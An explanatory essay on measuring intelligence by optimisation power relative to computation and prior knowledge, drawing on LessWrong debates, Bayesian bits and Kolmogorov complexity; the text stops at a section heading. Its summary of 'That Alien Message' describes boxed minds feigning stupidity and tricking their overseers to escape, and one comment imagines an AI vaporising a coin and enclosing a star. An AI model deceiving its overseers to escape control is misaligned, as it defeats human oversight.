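# Measuring intelligence relative to computation and prior knowledge

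## The 2009 dispute and the ideas it uses

A measure of intelligence can count only what a system achieves, or it can judge that achievement relative to the computation the system performed and the knowledge its makers gave it before it started. In August 2009, readers of LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence, argued over which of these resources should count. The dispute began on 15 August, when a pseudonymous user posted *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* (SforSingularity, 2009). The post defended an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and the dangers of advanced AI. A commenter, Silas Barta, objected, and most of the 22 comments under the post are an exchange between Barta and SforSingularity.

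The essay being defended, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), is mostly a story. On an alternative Earth the average IQ is 140 on our scale, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night stars across the galaxy begin to change brightness, one per second, each by a factor of exactly 256, with a timing that looks regular only from Earth. The bright and dim stars encode a string of 4,194,304 bits, which takes about a month and a half to arrive. The bits form a grid, and two explanations survive years of scrutiny: the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton (an array of cells that change by a fixed rule). A second grid arrives ten years later, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the projection. The third requires a major revision of the physics, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expected.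 Millennia later the senders are still trying to teach humanity the word "rock". The humans conclude that they live in a simulation on the senders' computer, pretend to be stupid, talk their way onto the senders' network, and trick someone there into mixing the vials that produce their first nanomachines. By then half a billion years have passed for the humans, but three days for the senders, since the senders began to talk. The humans are in the position of an AI in a box.

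Yudkowsky concluded that human scientists, even Einstein, do not come close to using their observations efficiently. He added that a superintelligence reasoning by Bayes' rule would be considering general relativity by the third webcam frame of a falling apple. One reader, Will Pearson, asked for a proof of concept. He suggested taking an existing design for a general problem-solver, making it prefer simple hypotheses, and showing it the bent blade of grass or the three frames. He wrote that he would be surprised if anything like modern physics came out. Yudkowsky answered that anyone with an AI able to do this had either already made it safe or already doomed everybody, so the evidence would be difficult or dangerous to collect.

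### What the participants argued

Fifteen months later, SforSingularity thought Pearson had his proof of concept. He pointed to a program by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell that found conserved quantities in measurements of swinging pendulums, and to Adam, a robot from Aberystwyth and Cambridge. Adam formed hypotheses about which genes in baker's yeast code for certain enzymes, devised and ran experiments to test them, and interpreted the results. National Geographic's *Enter Adam, the Robot Scientist* reported that the papers on the program and the robot appeared in the same issue of *Science*.

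His conclusion from the two systems was narrower than the essay's claim. He wrote that neither was a superintelligence, and that extrapolating from them was like guessing an Olympic sprinter's speed from a crawling baby. He also acknowledged that the Cornell researchers had picked an easily analysed physical system and represented it with equations, which were known to suit it. Still, he guessed that the program had taken hours or minutes to do a job no human could do by looking, and he expected that after ten more years of progress a $500 machine would do it in seconds. He concluded that readers should give more weight to the hypothesis that a superintelligence would vastly outperform people on some narrow task of physical modelling.

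Barta's first reply became the highest-scoring comment in the thread. He wrote that researchers can easily make a machine look clever. If the correct hypothesis takes 90 bits to specify, they supply 89 of them and then marvel when the machine works out the one that is missing. His example was a starfish-shaped robot that appeared to discover its own body plan and teach itself to walk. He said its builders had supplied almost all of the correct model of its body, leaving only a few parameters to solve for. The same group had built the pendulum program, and Barta thought they had again done most of the cognitive labour themselves, by choosing what the machine would observe and what sort of law it would look for.

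Yudkowsky agreed with the person who had criticized his defender. He commented that the Cornell result did not support what he had said about a Bayesian superintelligence, and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". Michael Vassar asked whether he meant no support or just very little, since even the early computer Univac's superiority at arithmetic and the strength of a tractor are surely some evidence that machines can outdo people.

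SforSingularity continued to defend the Cornell program. He predicted that it would still work with significant air resistance if someone added a term for the energy in the air. Barta predicted that it would fail with the same instruments and recorded variables, and said that adding the right instruments would mean doing even more of the work for the machine. SforSingularity also argued that the program was fast, because a person given the same raw data would need years to write down a conserved quantity by hand. Barta replied that from such a baseline one could equally ask whether the machine had replicated itself, found its own energy source, or persuaded humans to fund its research. He said that every person and every machine does at least some narrow task very well, and he objected to equating the task with the intelligence it took to get to it.

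Barta had remarked in passing that air long hid the laws of motion from natural philosophers. Douglas Knight replied that dense objects are cheap and that racing two different weights down a slope doesn't even require a clock, so he found it puzzling that nobody before Galileo produced a precise account of earthbound motion. He suspected that we have forgotten which steps were hard. Barta answered that he had meant the work of recognising in the first place that motion would be much simpler to describe in a vacuum.

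The remarks most relevant to measuring intelligence come in the middle of the thread. SforSingularity had written that feats like Cornell's should raise one's estimate that a superintelligence could think of general relativity in under a second. Barta agreed that it could, given enough processing speed, but replied that a test for intelligence would "normalize for elementary processing operations". By that standard, a machine is more intelligent if it reaches the right hypothesis without sweeping through billions of longer ones first. He added that a learner that starts with only a preference for simple hypotheses has to rule out many universes before it gets to ours. He concluded that we do not want truly general intelligence, and would rather have "intelligence with a strong prior tilted toward the working of this universe".

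SforSingularity agreed that we would want to bias the machine quite strongly toward hypotheses we believe. Barta then raised difficulties for his own proposal. Someone would have to put human knowledge into a form that the machine could update, and the machine would hold beliefs it could not have generated. Suppose it began with a high prior on the pendulum equations and found that they seemed not to apply to most "featherless bipeds". Barta asked whether it could identify the observations that had justified the equations, and whether it could tell when they apply at all or would let them taint its reasoning about much higher-level subjects, such as social psychology. SforSingularity agreed that this was a reason not to "go overboard with priors", but said that human psychology also has underlying statistical laws.

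The exchange raises three questions. The first is whether a score for intelligence should be divided by the number of elementary operations, the basic steps of computation, a system used. Barta said it should, but did not say how to calculate the score. A later section discusses Yudkowsky's candidate, optimisation power, which rates an outcome by how unlikely a random draw would be to do as well. The second question is whether the knowledge a system started with should also count against it, as the complaint about the 89 bits implies. The third is whether anyone should want a learner that starts with simplicity alone, since it must work through so many other possible universes.

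### Priors and bits of evidence

A prior is the set of probabilities that a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees any data. Bayes' rule prescribes how the data should change them, and the rule is easiest to use with odds. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, gives the example of a couple, Andrew and Betty, one of whom has promised to collect you from the airport. You have no idea which, so the prior odds for Betty against Andrew are 1:1. A blue car is already waiting when you arrive, and it honks. Andrew is twice as likely as Betty to take the blue car, Betty is four times as likely to honk, and Betty is twice as likely to be there on time. If the three observations are independent, you multiply:

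(1:1) × (1:2) × (4:1) × (2:1) = 8:2 = 4:1

The odds are now 4 to 1 that the driver is Betty, a probability of 80%.

Counting factors of two turns the multiplication into addition, and each factor of two is one bit of evidence. The blue car counts as −1 bit for Betty, the honk as +2 and the punctuality as +1, for a total of +2 bits. Each bit in favour of a hypothesis doubles its odds rather than its probability. Starting from even odds, five successive bits raise the probability from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and then 97%.

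Counting evidence in bits is more useful when the right answer starts as one of very many possibilities. In *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a lottery with 131,115,985 possible tickets and a black box that always beeps for the winning ticket but beeps for a losing one only a quarter of the time. A beep is four times as likely for the winner, so each independent box that beeps supplies 2 bits. After thirteen beeps, the odds that a ticket is the winner are only about 1:2. After fourteen they are about 2:1, and after seventeen about 131:1, which leaves less than a 1% chance of error. Of the 34 bits from seventeen boxes, about 27 are needed to make one ticket as likely as all the others together, and the remaining 7 raise its probability above 99%.

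Barta relied on the same proportion when he wrote that noticing the right hypothesis is half the battle, and that most of the cognitive labour is over once a hypothesis has come to your attention. In another essay, *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky applies the arithmetic to scientific theories. Putting more than 50% on the correct candidate out of 100 million takes at least about 27 bits of evidence. A commenter there objected that a theorist can also be right by luck. That is true, but the rule is about how much confidence the evidence warrants.

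Yudkowsky also uses "bit" in a second, easily confused sense. In this sense, learning of an outcome that had a probability of 1/8 conveys three bits, since 1/8 is one half cubed. A reader, AlexMennen, correctly objected that these are different quantities. Suppose that a hypothesis has a prior probability of 1/8, which is odds of 1:7. Being told that it is true conveys three bits in the second sense and makes it certain. Three bits of evidence, in the first sense, multiply the odds by eight, to 8:7, a probability of about 53%. AlexMennen noted that the two measures converge as the prior probability approaches zero, so the difference seldom matters for the very improbable hypotheses in the lottery or in physics, but it does matter when there are only a handful of candidates.

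### Description length and the Occamian prior

Where should the prior come from, if nobody has counted the tickets? The answer that Barta had in mind makes it depend on simplicity, and for that simplicity needs a number. The description length of something is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity and written K. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very small K, because a program of one line can print them. A record of a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has a K close to a million, because no program does much better than to contain the whole record. (The length also depends on the programming language, which a later section takes up.)

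The measure does not always match everyday intuitions about what is simple. Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor* considers someone who explains the sequence 0101010101 by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. Although this explanation is short in English, mentioning the witch doesn't shorten a message that has to convey both the explanation and the data, because the message must still specify which digits she caused. The phrase "01, five times" specifies all the digits without her.

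Barta's 90 bits make sense as a description length. There are 2<sup>90</sup> strings of 90 bits, about 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup>, and fixing 89 of the bits leaves two strings.

An Occamian prior gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. In the usual version, each additional bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis of length K gets a weight proportional to 2<sup>−K</sup>. A 10-bit hypothesis therefore starts out favored 8 to 1 over a 13-bit one, and three bits of evidence for the longer one make them equally probable. Solomonoff's universal prior makes this idea exact and covers every hypothesis that a computer could run. The programs together predict what comes next, each weighted by its length and by how well it fits the data so far.

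Those programs include complete descriptions of our universe and a great many others. A learner with what Barta called an "untainted" Occamian prior has no reason to favour ours beyond the length of its description, but a tilted prior provides one. Suppose that the 13-bit hypothesis resembles our world and the 10-bit one does not, and that a designer who knows this multiplies the weight of the longer one by 16. The designer has given the learner four bits of prior knowledge, and the longer hypothesis is now twice as probable as the shorter one before the learner has observed anything.

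## Optimisation power: how small a target was hit

Barta wanted a test of intelligence to take into account the number of elementary operations a system used. Dividing an achievement by that number requires a measure of the achievement, which Yudkowsky (2008) had proposed in *Optimization* eleven months earlier. His example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. Almost every other arrangement of those atoms is not a car, and most of the arrangements that do run would suit a driver less well. Shuffling the parts of the air conditioner, for example, nearly always produces a car without air conditioning. The designers therefore hit a very small target in a very large space of arrangements, and Yudkowsky proposed measuring their achievement by the smallness of that target.

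The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worse to better by the lights of the system you are measuring.
2. Take a baseline measure, which gives each outcome the weight it would have if nothing were optimising. If the outcomes are finite in number, you can simply count them.
3. Look at the outcome the system achieved. Add up the weights of all outcomes that rank at least as high, including that one, and divide by the total weight.
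4. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of this share.

The share is the probability that a random draw would do at least as well as the system did, so for an outcome x:

optimisation power = −log<sub>2</sub> P(a random draw ranks at least as high as x)

With eight equally weighted outcomes, a system that brings about the best one has hit a target containing 1/8 of the outcomes and scores 3 bits. The second-best outcome scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. The worst scores zero. If only one outcome in a million is at least as good as the one achieved, the score is log<sub>2</sub>(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, and each further bit halves the target.

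The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) points out that you would need far more than a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithm also lets us add scores from unrelated problems. A system that hits a target of 1/4 on one problem and 1/8 on an unrelated one has hit a target of 1/32 on the pair, so its scores of 2 bits and 3 bits add up to 5 bits.

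The economist Robin Hanson commented on Yudkowsky's first post that without some limit on the possible preference orderings, you might explain any behaviour as the optimisation of something. For example, if you flip a coin 30 times, whatever string comes up had about one chance in a billion, so a mind that wanted exactly that string would score 30 bits. To prevent this, Yudkowsky proposes attributing preferences to a system only if stating them, along with its power, shortens your whole description of what happens. A preference for a random-looking string doesn't shorten the description, but a preference for winning shortens it a lot in the case of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, because you can predict that Deep Blue will win without being able to predict its moves.

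### Easy targets and hard ones

Shane Legg, who had worked on formal definitions of machine intelligence and later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments under *Optimization* that the relative size of a target is not enough to show how hard it is to find. A tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space is smooth and slopes towards the optimum, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure or misleading structure.

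The score can differ widely from the difficulty of the search, as two invented examples show. Suppose a program searches points with ten coordinates, each with 1,000 possible values, and prefers points closer to a certain peak. There are 10<sup>30</sup> points, so reaching the peak scores 99.7 bits. A program that moves one coordinate by one unit at a time, and keeps every change that helps, gets there in fewer than 10,000 successful moves. The second example is a lock that has an 80-bit key and gives no sign of progress until it opens. Finding the key scores 80 bits, almost 20 fewer than reaching the peak, but takes about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> tries on average, or about 19 million years at a billion tries per second.

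A commenter, Andy the Programmer, thought there must be a way to transform the hard space into the terms of the easy one and then compare the targets. Legg agreed that sorting the points by desirability would do this, since the best point would then be first on the list. But sorting the points already solves the problem, so finding the best one no longer tests the optimiser.

Yudkowsky replied that we should separate the optimisation a program does from the effort of writing it. If you were a far better programmer than any human, and could write Deep Blue as easily as you now compute the Fibonacci sequence, you wouldn't give the program much credit, but it would play chess just as well. Deep Blue's programmers put in a fixed amount of effort and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button, while Kasparov had to exert himself in every game. Yudkowsky thought Kasparov should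 be compared with Deep Blue. He would compare the programmers only with something like natural selection, and perhaps count the economy that built their hardware along with them.

He also distinguished both kinds of work from how hard a problem feels. You don't find it difficult to regulate your heartbeat, but part of your brainstem and many gene networks are continuously optimising your body. When Legg answered that none of this affected his point, Yudkowsky repeated that the mental effort a problem seems to need is different from the optimisation power exerted in solving it, and that both are different from the intelligence used.

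He was right about Deep Blue, because how easily someone could write a chess program has no bearing on how well it plays. In the comments under *Measuring Optimization Power*, he gave the similar case of a recently built program that plays provably correct checkers from the standard starting position. He thought it absurd to conclude that playing checkers takes no optimisation because a known, deterministic method exists. He considered the checkers program the most powerful optimiser possible for that game, though perhaps not the most efficient.

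However, the same search program on the same computer would finish the hill in a moment and never finish the lock, so the difference between them has nothing to do with how they feel to a programmer. Phil Goetz, another commenter under the original post, made this version of the objection hard to avoid with the example of making a vector as short as possible. You can enlarge the space as much as you like, by widening the range of the coordinates or adding more of them, and the score grows even though the problem doesn't get harder by any of Yudkowsky's three standards. With 1,000 values per coordinate, each additional coordinate adds about ten bits.

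Legg thought only a strong believer in the no-free-lunch theorems, under which all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, could deny his point. In his last comment, he returned to Yudkowsky's proposal to use the number "to quantify the power of a mind". On problems like Goetz's, a very simple algorithm on very modest hardware would get a massive score, but Legg said it was clearly not a powerful mind in any reasonable sense.

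Yudkowsky did not reply to that comment, but he conceded part of it that October in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), where he granted that some spaces are easier to search than others. He preferred to deal with this by asking how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches the space. He doubted that any space is inherently easy to search, except relative to random selection. For example, natural selection would move down a smooth slope in small steps, while a human would look at the first and second derivatives and leap.

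This is a good reason to doubt that there is one scale of difficulty for all searchers, but it doesn't make the score a good measure of minds. The score can compare two systems with the same preferences on the same problem, because the one with more bits has achieved the better outcome. Across different problems, it can rank a trivial program above a remarkable one. Yudkowsky himself defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, not as raw bits in an arbitrary domain, and efficiency depends on the resources used.

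### Ten million bits

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, complained that Yudkowsky had given no precise examples, and gave two problems as examples himself. The first is to output 10 million bits so that no two consecutive bits are different. The second is to output 10 million bits that make a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file.

Only two of the 2<sup>10,000,000</sup> possible strings, all zeros and all ones, solve the first problem. That is a share of 2<sup>−9,999,999</sup>, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits. Ord estimated that the second problem has millions of times more solutions. A million times more would lower the score by about 20 bits, to 9,999,979, and the real number of pleasant songs must be much larger, which would lower it further. The second problem therefore scores lower, even though it takes much more of what we would call intelligence than the first, which a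 few lines of code can solve.

Yudkowsky's reply appears under both *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. He argues that a mind too dumb to see the pattern in the first problem (which he calls "alternating-bits", although Ord's bits never alternate) might need intense effort to get each bit right, while another mind might find it very easy to sing MP3s. Ord thinks the first problem is simple, he says, because a short program solves it and Ord's own mind invented that program without apparent effort. He adds that the first problem would be the harder one if you had to submit random strings to a tester and could not look inside it.

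You can measure the program's work separately from its author's. A Python program that prints ten million zeros needs only 16 characters, or 128 bits. Filling those bits at random would produce that program once in 2<sup>128</sup> attempts on average. By the same formula, writing the program scores at most 128 bits, and running it scores 9,999,999 bits.

Another commenter was not satisfied by the sealed tester. If it returns only "good" or "bad", the problem with fewer solutions is harder. If it returns a grade, and the solver can learn from each one, the constant string is again much easier to find than the song. This is Legg's point about smooth slopes. Ord also asked about a large travelling-salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through many cities) with only two acceptable output strings. If the output is 10 million bits long, a solution must score the same 9,999,999 bits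 as the constant string, because the formula uses only the ranking and the weights.

### What would have happened otherwise

Those scores all come from counting each possible output once. The definition allows other baseline measures, and the result can depend heavily on the choice. Suppose a program has to print a whole number, with smaller numbers counting as better, and it prints 0. The program scores 33 bits if the printer can handle numbers of up to ten digits, but 66 bits for the same output if the printer can handle up to twenty.

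A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested using Solomonoff's universal prior as the baseline. This solves the problem in Ord's example, because short programs print the constant strings. Those strings then have a large weight, and the score falls from almost ten million bits to 128 or fewer (if you measure description length in Python). The universal prior doesn't help with Legg's example. If the peak of the hill is at ten arbitrary coordinates, no short program prints them, so the peak has a tiny weight under this prior too, and the program that climbs to it one step at a time still scores about 100 bits.

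Yudkowsky was wary of replacing equal weights with weights that reflect what seems obvious to you, because then, he wrote, "you're bringing your own intelligence into the problem". But equal weights are also a choice, and outside of games and strings it's often unclear what to count.

The baseline should describe what would happen "in the absence of optimization", and Alex Altair asks what that phrase means in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012). It could mean that the matter of the optimiser is gone, that it is there but does nothing, or that it never existed. The question seems manageable for an AI in a black box, but Altair could not see how to answer it for evolution or a forest fire. One commenter proposed replacing the optimiser's output with random noise. If an AI acts on the world only through a one-gigabit connection, you would give equal weight to each of the 2<sup>1,000,000,000</sup>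 signals it could send in a second. A paralysed person would then lose no optimisation power, since no signal from the brain would have moved their arm. Altair objected that random output is not a neutral default because it can be very destructive. For example, a car with random controls jerks around and hits things instead of sitting still like a car with no capabilities.

The baseline also depends on what the person measuring knows. In the comments under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), one reader worried that if you knew everything, nothing would surprise you, so nothing would count as an optimiser. Another replied that the measure is how surprised you would be if you believed no optimiser was present. That is the right reading of Yudkowsky's definition, but it requires you to imagine the world without the optimiser and with everything else unchanged, which is Altair's difficulty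 again. A third reader argued that finding the default distribution is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and you must already know this to choose a baseline that reflects it.

### Rarity and evidence

Yudkowsky claimed that his measure "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", because a highly optimised outcome is strong evidence for an optimiser. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) objects that this only describes how one would infer anything by Bayes' rule, and does not help with, for example, judging the pace of AI development. Treating the score as an amount of evidence is also a mistake, which a commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* compared to the fallacy behind p-values.

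Bits of evidence come from a likelihood ratio, which compares two hypotheses. Optimisation power uses only the hypothesis that there is no optimiser, and measures how probable an outcome at least as good as the actual one would be. The commenter supposed we know in advance that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, and we then see an outcome worth 10 bits. A random draw would be that good only once in 1,024 times, but an optimiser would never have done so badly, so the outcome is evidence *against* an optimiser.

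The two quantities agree in a special case. If an optimiser was certain to land in the top 1/1,024 of outcomes, and all you learn is that the outcome is in that region, the likelihood ratio is 1,024 and you have 10 bits of both. The commenter noted that the quantities also correspond if an optimiser is equally likely to achieve any number of bits, though you still have to subtract a constant from the optimisation power to get the evidence. For example, if an optimiser's score is equally likely to fall in each one-bit interval from 0 to 1,000, landing between 20 and 21 bits has a probability of 1/1,000 with the optimiser and 2<sup>−21</sup> without it. That is about 11 bits of evidence rather than 20.

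### Adding how much better an outcome is

A ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Stuart Armstrong objects that the score measures how hard a solution would be to find by chance, but not how good it is. An AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, is not one to fear. A commenter answered that the small gain is a property of the problem. If half of all solutions already achieve 99% of the possible value, one bit is enough to reach that level and another hundred can't add much.

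A system can also have large effects while exerting little optimisation power. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not come up heads on its next flip. The AI exerts only about one bit of optimisation power, even though it vaporises the coin and then builds a sphere around a star to power its search for any sign that it was tricked.

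Altair tried to include the size of the gains by using a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. He wanted the score to have the same sign as the change in expected utility and a constant positive score to mean exponential growth, so he divided the rate of change of expected utility by the absolute value of expected utility. This score depends on where the utility function's zero is set, which is arbitrary. If expected utility is 10 and rising by 1 per day, the score is 0.1. Adding 90 to every utility changes none of the preferences, but it lowers the score to 0.01. In the comments under Altair's post, AlexMennen suggested a better normalisation for the version with random output, which takes the expected utility of what the agent did, subtracts the average over its options, and divides by the standard deviation over those options. The result doesn't depend on the zero or the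 unit, though you still have to specify the options.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* took up the problem eleven years later. It scores an action by the average optimisation power of its possible outcomes. It also explores a version that uses utilities, so that the second-best of three outcomes would count for more when it is almost as good as the best. The candidate measures every utility from the worst outcome and calculates the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But the worst outcome then contributes nothing to the total, so the second-best of three always gets a share of 1 and a score of zero.

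The post rejects the candidate for a different reason, which is that outcomes that can't happen affect it. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 9 and 10. The best scores log<sub>2</sub>(19/10), or 0.93 bits. Add an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000, and the best scores 1.58 bits. (The post has such an outcome driving the score down without limit, but by its own formula the score approaches Yudkowsky's original one.)

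The post also examines a proposal by John Wentworth, who converts a utility function into a probability distribution so that maximising expected utility is the same as minimising a description's length in bits. The equivalence is exact, but the extra bits of one action over another are just its extra expected utility, so multiplying all utilities by five gives five times as many bits.

A sequel in August 2023 asked whether any measure could do better. Let p be the default distribution over a finite set of outcomes, q the distribution that an action brings about, and u a utility function. The sequel set out six conditions for a score:

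- It varies continuously with p, q and u.
- It stays the same if you multiply all utilities by a positive constant.
- It stays the same if you add a constant to all utilities.
- It is zero when the action leaves expected utility unchanged.
- It is higher for an action with higher expected utility.
- The score of a probabilistic mixture of two actions is the corresponding weighted average of their scores.

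A score satisfies all six if and only if it equals the expected value under q of some function v, where v is u rescaled by a positive factor and shifted so that its expected value under p is zero. The function v must also depend continuously on p and on the preferences that u represents. Any such score is therefore expected utility with a particular choice of zero and unit. One example is the gain in expected utility divided by the gap between the best and worst outcomes.

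The theorem needs one exception to continuity, for a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. You can shrink any utility function towards this one without changing its score, but the score at this one is zero. If the score were continuous there, every score would be zero, which contradicts the fifth condition.

The impossibility comes from a seventh, informal condition that a measure of optimisation should be interesting, meaning it should offer insights that are hard to get directly from utilities. The sequel presents its theorem as moderately strong evidence that no score satisfies all seven conditions, but the theorem doesn't rule out that some clever choice of unit would be interesting.

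The theorem doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over outcomes, because the measure fails three of the conditions. It isn't continuous, because raising the utility of a worse outcome until it ties with the one achieved suddenly enlarges the target. It isn't zero for an action that changes nothing. With eight equally likely outcomes, leaving the result to chance scores 1.1 bits on average. It can also give a higher score to an action with lower expected utility. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, an action that guarantees the middle one has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits, while a fair gamble between the worst and the best has an expected utility of 2 and scores 0.79 bits.

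Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up the averaging condition instead. His score is the smallest change to the default distribution that would produce a result at least as good, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between distributions. If a good and a bad outcome are equally likely by default, raising the chance of the good one to 90% scores 0.74 bits, and raising it to 99% scores 2.33 bits. Making it certain scores infinitely many bits, whereas Yudkowsky's measure would give one bit.

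Altair had by then come to think that utilities belong to a different subject. In his comments under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he argued that an agent needs them to choose between gambles, but that optimisation is only the movement of a system's state up an ordering. In natural selection, mutations arise and some organisms die, and nothing has to weigh how much better one state is than another. On that view, most of the six conditions are too strong. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) describes a problem with relying on orderings alone. If a system passes through many states over time, there is no principled way to add up their ranks. You can only pick one of them, such as the median, and which one to pick is another free choice.

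## Dividing by the computation used

Optimisation power depends only on the outcome, so a system can score highly for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Hanson wrote that he did not yet see how optimisation power differed from wealth and power, which also let people reach goals that were unlikely beforehand. Another reader imagined telling the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He could then achieve far more than Einstein, who wouldn't know to log in, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

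The formula also leaves out the amount of work done. Tim Tyler complained that it doesn't include the number of trials. In a comment on *How to measure optimisation power*, he wrote that if you ignore the evaluations, time and resources used, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Such a search gets the highest score without any insight, because trying every possibility will eventually find the best one.

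The reply to Tyler was that time limits already affect the outcome. If someone is going to smash an AI in a year unless it produces something, and it spends the year on an exhaustive search, it achieves nothing and scores zero. Tyler largely accepted this, but he pointed out that ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it get different scores, so somebody still has to specify the limits. His opponent answered that this isn't a problem if the score is for a complete system, including its hardware and power supply, rather than for an algorithm.

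With that answer, the formula still holds, but it can no longer compare designs. One computer would take about 19 million years on average to open the lock with the 80-bit key. Twenty million such computers, all running the same program, would open it in about a year and score 80 bits, while the single computer would still be at zero.

Yudkowsky wanted to account for resources because natural selection has produced bees, beavers and humans, but took 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, 10<sup>44</sup> experiments to do so. He thought human engineers given as much time and as many experiments would make products overwhelmingly superior to biology. He called natural selection the degenerate case of design, with an intelligence of zero.

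Zero is too low by his own measure. The best of 10<sup>44</sup> random draws would typically score about 146 bits, enough to specify only 73 bases of DNA, and natural selection has done much better by building on partial successes. A commenter, Adam Ierymenko, added that evolution has improved its own search methods, for example through sexual reproduction and mutation rates that respond to stress. But evolution still needs a vast number of trials, and a measure that ignores them would make it look at least as intelligent as humans.

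### Efficient cross-domain optimisation

On 28 October 2008, the day after he published *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed that intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Optimization" here refers to what the bits measure.

The term "cross-domain" excludes specialists. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, and neither can do the other's job, but a human who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. Deep Blue operated only in the domain of chess. If the rules had let Kasparov use any means to win, he could have kicked the computer off the table. That takes very little optimisation compared with examining hundreds of millions of moves per second, but Deep Blue could neither model it nor resist it. Yudkowsky described the human domain as something like "not too complicated processes in low-entropy lawful universes". He didn't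 require success in every possible universe, which he thought no mind could achieve.

"Efficient" is the word that brings in computation. Yudkowsky had once heard a senior AI researcher suggest quantifying the intelligence of an AI by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. It reminded him of a complaint by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, that people count lines of code as produced when they should count them as spent. Hardware, in the same way, is a cost, so Yudkowsky suggested measuring optimisation power as before and dividing by it:

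intelligence = optimisation power ÷ resources used

One reader noticed that the ratio covers only two of the three words, since it doesn't depend on how many domains a system can handle. Another thought "efficient" was unnecessary, because the function that the system has to optimise can include any efficiency criterion. That works if an examiner sets the task, but Yudkowsky scores a system by its own preferences, so a system that doesn't care how long it takes would not be penalised for taking forever.

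He also mentioned the alternative of measuring how much prior cognitive optimisation it would take to get the same result with equal or fewer resources. A later summary, *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, restates this as dividing by the amount of prior optimisation somebody had to do on the system. This reverses the effect, because a mind that is harder to design counts as more intelligent in the original wording, while in the summary its designers' work lowers its measured intelligence.

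### A search with a stored answer

Suppose a program has to find a hidden whole number between 1 and 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576). In one step, it can check either whether the hidden number equals a chosen value or whether it is larger than that value. Finding the number scores 20 bits, whichever method the program uses.

Testing numbers at random takes about a million steps on average, so this method scores about 0.00002 bits per step. Bisection checks whether the number is in the upper half of the remaining range, discards the wrong half, and repeats. It always needs 20 steps, so it scores exactly one bit per step. A third program contains the number because its author knew it and typed it in, so it takes one step and scores 20 bits per step.

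Counting operations alone therefore rewards a memorised answer most, and the program that does no searching looks twenty times as intelligent as bisection. The village idiot's password has the same effect. One remedy is to move the hidden number. If every position is equally likely, the stored answer is right only once in 2<sup>20</sup> attempts, and its average falls to that of random testing:

| Method | Steps | Bits per step, if the stored answer is right | Bits per step, averaged over all hidden numbers |
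|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | about 1,000,000 on average | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Bisection | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Stored answer | 1 | 20 | 0.00002 |

This is a good reason to keep "cross-domain" in the definition even though it isn't in the ratio. But varying the tasks helps only if the system's author can't anticipate them. If the author has seen all 1,000 numbered puzzles in a test, the system can look up each answer in one step from a 20,000-bit table. François Chollet, an AI researcher, later proposed a measure that counts such knowledge against a system, as the next section explains.

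In the 2009 thread under SforSingularity's post, Barta wanted a test for intelligence to "normalize for elementary processing operations", which could mean dividing by the number of operations or allowing every system the same number. Either correction would favor a machine whose builders had supplied most of the answer, which Barta had complained about in his first comment. A machine that starts with 89 of the hypothesis's 90 bits needs only one test to find the last, and if it gets credit for the whole hypothesis, it scores 90 bits in a single trial. To address both of Barta's complaints, a test needs one correction for searching through billions of hypotheses and another for the bits the builders supplied.

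He sensibly chose to count operations rather than seconds. In the comments under *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader suggested scoring an agent in bits per second. The answer was that such a score would rise with processor speed, although a desk calculator that runs a billion times faster is still not intelligent. Counting operations avoids this problem, because a faster processor performs the same operations in less time.

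You still have to decide which unit of computation to count. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared simulated annealing, a randomised search that needs only a score for each candidate, with gradient descent, which calculates the slope and follows it. You may prefer annealing when millions of evaluations are practical but calculating the derivatives isn't. Suppose annealing makes a million trials at 1,000 operations each, while gradient descent makes 1,000 trials at 10 million operations each. Gradient descent then uses a thousandth of the trials but ten times the operations, so which method used less computation depends on whether you count trials or operations.

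### Hanson's production function

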